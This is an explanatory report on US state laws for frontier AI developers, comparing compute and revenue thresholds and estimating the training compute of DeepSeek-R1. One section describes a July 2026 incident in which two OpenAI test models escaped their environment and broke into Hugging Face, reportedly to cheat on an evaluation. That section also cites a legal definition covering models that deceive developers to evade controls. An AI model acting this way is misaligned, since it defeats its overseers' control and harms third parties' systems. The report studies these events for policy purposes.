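Under SB 53, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A protein model that did only one kind of task could therefore exceed 10^26 operations without being a frontier model.

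The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered, though pretraining alone would not have reached the threshold. Unlike the preamble to the EU's AI Act, the definition doesn't mention the computation used to generate synthetic data.

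The duties fall on the "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has itself used or intends to use more than the threshold amount of computation. Because intended use counts, a developer comes under the law when training begins, before the total reaches 10^26.

The same wording appears to allow a frontier model that has no frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the result appears to be a frontier model. But neither company used 10^26 operations itself, so neither is a frontier developer and nobody owes any duties. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model also doesn't become a frontier developer unless the fine-tuning itself takes more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold was less than a third as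 high.

### The second tier: revenue above $500 million

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control. The main duties in SB 53 divide as follows:

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results |
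| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and about compliance with their own framework |
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes, with a review at least once a year |
| Send the Office summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models | No | Yes, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |

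Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly here, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 fell outside it.

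The basic transparency report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. The report does not have to include test results. A developer below $500 million also does not have to assess catastrophic risk under this part of the law.

California's law departs from Heim and Koessler's proposal, in which test results determine the safeguards. In California, compute triggers little more than the "frontier" label and incident reporting. Whether a developer must also explain how it handles the risk of a catastrophe depends on its revenue, which does not measure what its models can do.

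California legislators added the revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a July 2025 analysis by the State Assembly. A second Assembly analysis, from September, describes late amendments that raised that threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. It also lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters.

Revenue has some practical advantages over training cost as a measure. Companies already calculate it, accountants check it, and it doesn't depend on how efficiently a developer uses its chips. The total includes the whole corporate group's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI, so a start-up owned by a big carmaker could count as a large frontier developer before it sells anything.

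The weakness of a revenue threshold is that investors can pay for an enormous training run long before a company earns much. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the first model above 10^26 was Grok 3. Its developer, xAI, was then less than two years old. An independent company like that might have had billions of dollars in funding and still have been in California's lower tier. The threshold is also based on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue passes $500 million in March doesn't get the extra duties until the following January.

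### The yearly review

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology has to consider whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" need updating. The goal for the first is relative: it should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must take account of similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and of comments from industry, academics, the open-source community and government. It must also consider three practical questions:

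- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them
- how complicated it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Heim and Koessler claimed these strengths for compute. A capability test would do badly on at least the first criterion. The department could still recommend one, but the criteria favour keeping a compute threshold and changing the number of operations.

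The department can only recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to pass another law to make them. Under SB 1047 an agency could have changed the compute figure by regulation, and the September amendments to SB 53 replaced a rulemaking power with the review. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises the present scope as clear but raises concerns about this arrangement. It puts the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency at 16 months, slower than some estimates. Even at that rate, developers would need only a tenth of the computation for the same ability after about four and a half years. A yearly review is frequent enough to notice that, but it is less certain that legislators would act on it every time.

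### How New York's RAISE Act changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was final. The original bill resembled SB 1047. The State Senate's text defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The definition also included models made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

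The distillation clause would have covered models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. At the two sets of prices used earlier, $5 million buys between 2.6 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 operations, or 3 to 7 percent of the main threshold. The clause was a direct response to the problem that distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability.

The duties, however, applied only to "large developers", which a legal note on JD Supra describes as those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation to train such models. Accredited colleges doing academic research were exempt. A small company that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer, so the distillation clause mainly affected rich laboratories that distilled their own big models into cheaper ones.

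Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators that they would amend it in the new session, a common procedure in New York. The amendment became law in March 2026 and replaced the original text. Hochul wanted a common benchmark with California. The new definition of a frontier model keeps 10^26 but drops the $100 million condition and the distillation clause. A large frontier developer is now one with revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

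The amendment narrows the class of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster says in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but it also creates a lower tier that the original act didn't have. A start-up that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $90 million would have had no duties under the original act. Now it must publish a transparency report. A start-up that spent $200 million would have had the full duties and now has only the basic ones, as long as its revenue stays low.

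New York also made clear that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, however large they are. For large frontier developers, the state added requirements that California lacks, including disclosure statements and fees, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes.

### What Illinois adds

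Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws, so a developer is in the same tier in all three states. Its definition of catastrophic risk also starts from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

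The main addition in Illinois is that large frontier developers must have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. No US law had required this before, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits for every developer of a covered model, even one without revenue, while Illinois doesn't require them for a low-revenue start-up that trains a model above 10^26 operations.

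Illinois also has stronger requirements for internal whistleblower reports, and it bars its cities and counties from regulating AI. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the transparency reports and audits start a year later, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Every frontier developer will have to publish basic information about a model, and large developers will also have to include their risk assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

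### Three developers

Three invented companies show how the two tests work together. Each offers its model in all three states.

- Alder has $5 billion in yearly revenue and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.
- Birch, an independent start-up, has $60 million in revenue and has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26.
- Cedar also has $5 billion in revenue. Its largest and best model took 8 × 10^25 operations and outperforms Alder's and Birch's.

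The training runs cost about $570 million, $230 million and $150 million at Meta's speed and the October 2026 rent. The table shows what each law would require once its duties are in force, and it also includes the two abandoned versions.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Full duties, including a yearly audit | Full duties, including a yearly audit | Nothing |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Full duties | Full duties | Nothing |
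| California, SB 53 | Transparency report with risk assessments, incident reports, published framework, summaries on internal use | Basic transparency report, incident reports | Nothing |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Much the same as California, plus disclosure statements and fees | Basic transparency report, incident reports | Nothing |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as California, plus a yearly independent audit | Basic transparency report, incident reports | Nothing |

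Birch gained the most from the switch to revenue. Under the abandoned versions, its position would also have depended on its training cost. On Clark's assumptions, 1.2 × 10^26 operations cost $84 million, so Birch would have been exempt from both versions. Under the present laws, the cost makes no difference. Birch has to describe its model but need not say whether it tested the model's ability to help with weapons. If Alder bought Birch, the group's revenue would immediately put Birch in the upper tier.

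Cedar's $150 million training run and high revenue are irrelevant because no state considers revenue until a developer crosses 10^26 operations. California encourages companies to report serious incidents with models below the threshold, but doesn't require it. If Cedar began a run that it intended to take past 10^26, it would immediately become a large frontier developer. It would then need a framework, but SB 53 requires that framework to cover only its frontier models, so its current model would still be exempt despite outperforming everyone else's. Real models also fall below the threshold, including several of Anthropic's leading Claude models of 2026.

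### Too many models or too few?

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests. Outside analysts estimated at the time that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's models did not exceed that threshold, although the Chinese company's systems had come close to the leading American ones.

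Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, cites these projections to argue that a category meant for a handful of exceptional systems will lose its purpose, and that developers of harmless models will have to pay for frameworks, audits and reports.

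The revenue test weakens that objection, because the expensive duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. One such company may account for many of the models, and a single framework can cover them all. A smaller developer with a harmless model above the threshold mostly has to publish a page of basic information, which many companies publish anyway. SB 53 accepts a system card, the document that developers often release with a new model, if it contains the required details.

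The Center's other complaint is harder to answer. Developers can distil a large model, prune it or store its parameters less precisely to get a cheaper model with much of the same ability, so two equally capable models may be subject to different rules. New York's original act addressed distillation by large developers, but legislators dropped that provision to match California.

Two reports from the autumn of 2026 support the states' general approach. *Regulating the Frontier*, by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This supports the duties themselves more than the choice of who should have them.

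*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), treats the choice of companies as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's working group, so the report comes partly from people who designed the approach. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence: companies disclose how they manage risk, public bodies check the claims, and lawmakers use the results to write better rules.

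On that view, leaving out Cedar is a bigger mistake than including a harmless model. California would get no risk assessment for the most capable model of the three, and the Department of Technology would have less evidence on whether the threshold should be lower.

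## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: an incident California's law did not cover

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents took part. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it did not require OpenAI to report the breach to the state.

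Three things could explain why the law did not cover the breach. The models might have used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, too few to count as frontier models. The breach might not have met the definition of a critical safety incident. Or the law might not cover models that only the developer uses. The evidence points to the second explanation but doesn't quite rule out the first. Internal use was at most a minor factor.

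### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

State officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. "Threshold" might suggest training compute, but the officials were describing the incident, not the models, and SB 53 has a separate test for incidents. It counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

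- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

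The breach could easily be called a loss of control, but nobody is known to have been hurt. It also did not cause the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk.

Only the clause on deception might have applied, since it doesn't require injury. OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls. It is a matter of judgement whether they did so by deceiving OpenAI and whether the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a stricter official might have disagreed with the state.

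Training compute is harder to rule out, because OpenAI has not published the figures for the two models. If both figures were below 10^26, SB 53 would not have required a report, however much damage the models did. But the state's response suggests that officials saw the problem in the law's definition of a critical safety incident. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on updating that definition to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large frontier developers had recently reported. The order does not mention training compute, and the change would not help with a model below 10^26, because under SB 53 only a frontier model can cause a critical safety incident.

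SB 53 doesn't exempt internal use. The California Legislature's summary of the bill describes assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's "internal use of its frontier models", and the definition of a critical safety incident does not require the model to be on the market. However, the law might not cover an incident partway through training. The developer's duties begin when the run starts, but the model arguably becomes a frontier model only when its training compute passes 10^26 operations.

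Even if OpenAI had been required to report the breach to California, the public might still have depended on the company to disclose it, because SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law.

### Wiener, OpenAI and the European notification

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks Newsom made a mistake in choosing the narrower law, according to Pho. The text of SB 1047 gives this criticism some support. The vetoed bill would have required developers to report a safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours, even if nobody had been injured. Such incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, provided that the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the risk had increased, but its case for not reporting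 would have been much weaker than it was under SB 53.

But if the models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the vetoed bill would not have covered the breach either. Wiener's criticism is therefore a good argument for defining incidents more broadly, but it doesn't show that California set the wrong compute threshold.

OpenAI published its own request for changes on August 21. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major AI laboratory to call for amendments. The company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. None of the changes Constantin lists concerns the compute threshold.

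OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach, but it would not cover a model that only disabled OpenAI's own monitoring. Newsom's order is broader because it refers to loss of control in general.

Stricter rules might also help OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said OpenAI might be able to absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than its competitors. OpenAI reported that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The harm to smaller companies would depend on which of them the duty covered. If it covered only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, start-ups would be exempt.

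OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The AI Act may not have required this, since it is unclear how far the Act covers models in a company's own tests. Still, the notification shows that a regulator could receive such a report without anyone having died. The EU's rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident, nor do they require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

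GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion, but measured against SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, the breach was a near miss. A law meant to give the state early evidence of danger should cover such cases. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who generally defend SB 53, also say California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

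Under a broader definition, the state would have to sort through many more reports, most of them about minor events. GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Both would make the extra reports more useful. For example, investigators can't reconstruct what hundreds of agents did if the developer has deleted the logs.

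### The state's November report

Newsom's order gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Besides the definition of an incident, he asked about placing independent auditors inside large frontier developers, having outsiders verify companies' safety reports, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the request revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including its shutdown requirement.

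The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Its advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations:

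- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.
- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

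The proposals would cover far more companies than SB 53 does. Read literally, "all AI companies" sets no compute or revenue threshold and would include a ten-person firm that fine-tunes a small model for dentists. Independent testing at every stage would be out of proportion for such a firm. The governor's office also describes the proposals as oversight of "powerful AI models", so it probably intends basic rules for everyone and heavier duties for the most capable developers. A bill would have to define which developers have the heavier duties, and the published recommendations don't give a numerical threshold.

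The report's recommendations, as listed by the governor's office, do not criticize California's reliance on the 10^26 threshold or blame it for the gap in the law's coverage in July. In response to the breach, they propose wider incident reporting, which matches Newsom's order. They also propose standards for all companies, which would make any compute threshold less important, but this does not mean the report found that the threshold caused the gap.

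The proposals will outlast Newsom's term. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to work with the legislature on them starting in January.

### AB 1: a lower threshold for the existing law

On December 7, 2026, the first day of the new session, California legislators introduced several AI bills, including AB 1 and SB 27, neither of which is law. The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, co-sponsors both, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, calls unusual. Mowshowitz supports both and says they carry out the November report's recommendations and in places go further.

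AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53 as the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. It would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and strengthen enforcement. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that the bill would also place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

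The lower threshold would cover Cedar, the hypothetical company in the previous section whose best model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and fell outside all three state laws. The lower threshold alone would not have made the Hugging Face breach reportable, because the breach would still have had to meet the definition of a critical safety incident. AB 1 has separate sections on such incidents, and they matter more than the compute figure for a case like the July breach.

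A threshold of 10^25 also covers about three times as many models by the end of 2026, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks has already objected to a federal draft that uses 10^25 for this reason, warning that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

Congress could also block California's bills. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when the California bills appeared.

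### SB 27: a billion dollars of research

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is meant to slow AI development. Becker and Bonta presented it at a press conference (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of the bill's definitions in *Analyzing SB 27*. They work on AI forecasting and policy at the AI Futures Project, want AI development to slow down, and have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors.

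SB 27's main limits would apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has spent more than $1 billion over the last 12 months on frontier AI research and development, including computation and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From April 1, 2027, such a company could use only up to a set percentage of its computation for frontier research. After last changing a frontier model's weights, it would also have to wait for a set period before using the model to automate that research. During the wait, it could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The bill currently leaves the percentage and the waiting period blank.

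| | SB 53 (in force) | SB 27 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Money test for the top tier of developers | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $1 billion spent on frontier research and development |
| Period for the money test | Previous calendar year | Last 12 months |
| Main duties for that tier | Publish a safety framework, assess risks and report | Limit the computation used for research, and delay using new models in it |

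The spending test has an advantage over a revenue test because it can cover a well-funded company that earns little. Birch, the invented start-up, is in California's lower tier today because its revenue is low. Under SB 27, it would face the same limits as an established company if its backers funded more than $1 billion of frontier research in a year, whatever its revenue.

A spending threshold is also less likely than a compute threshold to miss large developers as training methods improve. A developer that learns to train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations may drop below a compute threshold, but it will probably spend the savings on more experiments. Its research budget would then stay large, so SB 27 could still apply.

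The test also spares small companies. At the earlier estimate of $28.5 million for a training run of 10^25 operations, $1 billion would pay for about 35 runs, so a start-up that trains one or two such models would be far below the limit. This largely answers objections like Sacks's, at least for SB 27's restrictions on research. Those restrictions are much heavier than a duty to file reports, so applying them to the wrong company would do real damage.

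The case against the test is mostly about the 10^25 condition. Lifland and colleagues say that only research on models above 10^25 counts towards the $1 billion. On their reading, a company that spent $900 million on those models and another $900 million on smaller ones would escape the limits despite a research budget of $1.8 billion. The condition also requires the company to have trained one model above 10^25, but this hardly matters, since almost any company spending $1 billion on frontier research will have done so.

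Companies already have a legitimate reason to work on small models. Meta's test runs for Llama 3.1 were thousands of times smaller than the model they helped plan. A law would need to specify whether such experiments count as research on the big model. Spending on "frontier research" is also harder to verify than revenue because it is not a standard item in company accounts.

The waiting period and the research cap also apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues worry that a company could do its AI research with a new model just below that threshold, and that such a model may already be better than the older, larger ones the waiting period would allow. Whether they are right depends on how fast methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the rate DeepMind cited for language models up to 2023, a model trained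 with 10^25 operations could match one trained with 3 × 10^25 about 13 months earlier. Catching up within a six-month wait would require a halving time of less than four months, about twice as fast as the older rate. That is plausible if AI is now speeding up AI research.

Other objections concern enforcement. Developers could measure their own computation by whichever method gives the lowest share for research. Independent checks of their figures would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. A covered company could also let a start-up do research with its newest model and then benefit from the results, since the start-up would have no waiting period and its work would not count towards the company's cap.

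Lifland and colleagues still support the bill and think that, on a quite optimistic view, it might gain a year or so for safety research and further legislation. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below 10^25. The $1 billion test would still protect start-ups, but the drafters would need another way to define "frontier" research.

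## DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's reasoning models: capability gained after pretraining

An earlier model had already given reason to worry that one trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, the European threshold, could outperform much larger ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was trained with less than half that amount of compute but scored only a few points below OpenAI's o1 on a broad index of tests. R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI had released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

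Reasoning models gain much of their ability after pretraining, from reinforcement learning and from the extra computation they use on each answer. Smaller models can acquire some of that ability through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Each of these methods can make a model considerably more capable while barely changing its counted training compute.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost to train

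DeepSeek built R1 on the pretrained version of an earlier model, V3. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold, a thirtieth of the American one and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

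The chip-hours suggest that the estimate is plausible. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, so the estimate implies about 340 trillion FLOP per second on each chip, compared with the roughly 400 trillion Meta got from each of its H100s. V3's own post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2 percent of the total, so a regulator who ignored it would have undercounted the training compute only slightly.

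### What reinforcement learning added

DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to pretrained V3, without showing it any human-written worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. At each training step, the model received 32 questions, mainly in mathematics, programming and logic, and wrote 16 answers to each. Software checked whether each answer was correct, for example by running the model's code against test cases. It also gave credit for putting the reasoning and answer in the right format.

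The training then compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question:

A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and A determines how much training raises or lowers that answer's probability. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, and the 4 correct ones earn 1 point each while the rest earn nothing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already solves hard problems some of the time.

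DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

In a 2025 newsletter post with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI put the compute for this reinforcement learning at a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. DeepSeek's published settings suggest much less. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. If every one had reached the maximum length, they would have contained about 210 billion tokens. Writing a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so the total would be

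8 × (37 × 10^9) × (2.1 × 10^11) ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

or about 2 percent of pretraining. This leaves out some computation, such as the attention arithmetic. But most answers were far shorter than the maximum. Even with Epoch AI's higher figure, pretraining and reinforcement learning together come to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started again from pretrained V3 and alternated reinforcement learning with training on example answers. The table compares the results with those of the ordinary chat version of V3.

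| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions in many subjects) | 75.9 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |

The comparison probably understates what reinforcement learning contributed, because DeepSeek had already used an R1-series model to improve the chat version of V3. The gains were also uneven. R1-Zero did worse than V3 on MMLU-Pro, and Guo and colleagues report no huge improvement in software engineering, where checking answers took too long for large-scale reinforcement learning.

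OpenAI's models show a similar jump, though OpenAI has published less detail. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1 at its highest reasoning setting. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48 to 77 percent, and the score on a set of difficult mathematics problems rose from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI guessed that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have barely changed the scores. This assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which is also a guess. The gain came from both the extra training and the extra computation o1 used on each answer.

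### Whether the ranking held

Heim and Koessler expected such techniques to leave the ranking of models by compute roughly unchanged, because every developer could use them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* can be used to check this. It scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

R1 scored 139.3 on the index, against 127.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, which used about ten times as much compute. Grok 3, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, scored 138.7. The uncertainty ranges for R1 and Grok 3 overlap almost completely, so the two are best treated as tied. A law with a 10^26 threshold would have covered Grok 3 but not R1, which used less than a twentieth as much compute.

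Reinforcement learning explains only part of this. A March 2025 version of V3 scored 136.5, so DeepSeek was already getting far more from its compute than Meta had. That version came out after R1, so some of its score may come from what DeepSeek learned building R1.

Heim and Koessler's prediction was more accurate for the most capable models. OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.3 a month before R1 came out, and o3 reached 146.8 in April 2025. Well-funded American companies still held the top places at the end of that year. So the best models still came from developers with a lot of computing power. But a fixed threshold requires much more than that, because it also has to put models of similar ability on the same side.

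### How training has changed since R1

R1 is now nearly two years old, and developers no longer treat reinforcement learning as a small addition to pretraining. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reinforcement learning that starts with a tenth of pretraining's compute would match it in about five months. Growth that fast has to end soon afterwards, because a developer's total compute is limited. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic was running thousands of reinforcement learning environments by late 2026.

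The leading models improved faster over the same period. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on its index rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year for models that don't reason in this way.

Some people concluded that pretraining would bring little further improvement. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that new AI laws largely assumed that more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs, just as evidence was growing that this approach might be reaching its limits. His criticism of the laws has held up better than the forecast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, examined figures OpenAI had released for 13 of its models. They found that the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models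 had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured this on text from its own codebase, so the rate may be different for other kinds of text. But pretraining is clearly still improving, and a leading model of 2026 benefits from both pretraining and the training that follows it.

### Learning from a stronger model

Reinforcement learning is inefficient because the model has to find good answers by trial and error. R1-Zero generated thousands of tokens for each reward, and from many attempts it learned only that the final answer was wrong. A model can skip this search by training on R1's finished answers, which give it examples of successful reasoning and a correction at every token.

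DeepSeek used this method to train several smaller models on R1's outputs, and published them. Guo and colleagues report that they reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-following versions of the same models. The compute needed is small. Suppose a developer trains a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of R1's reasoning:

| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| R1 writes the text | 2 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^10 | 7.4 × 10^20 |
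| The smaller model trains on it | 6 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^10 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| Total | | 2.7 × 10^21 |

That is less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. If the developer starts from a published model, as DeepSeek did, someone else supplied almost all the compute behind the result.

In another form of distillation, the student learns to copy the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the teacher's text because they also show which other tokens were likely. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Meta used the technique to train its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one, Behemoth. Developers like distilled models because they are faster and cheaper to run, so the model the public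 uses may have had a fairly small training run of its own.

### More computation for each answer

A developer or user can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work for longer. The model can work through a problem at length, testing its results and correcting mistakes. It can also make several separate attempts, from which a person or program picks the best or most common answer. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME from 77.9 to 86.7 percent by combining several answers to each problem.

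Reinforcement learning teaches a model, among other things, to make use of extra compute at inference. R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, although DeepSeek never told the model to think for longer. When the company doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, answer lengths and scores both jumped.

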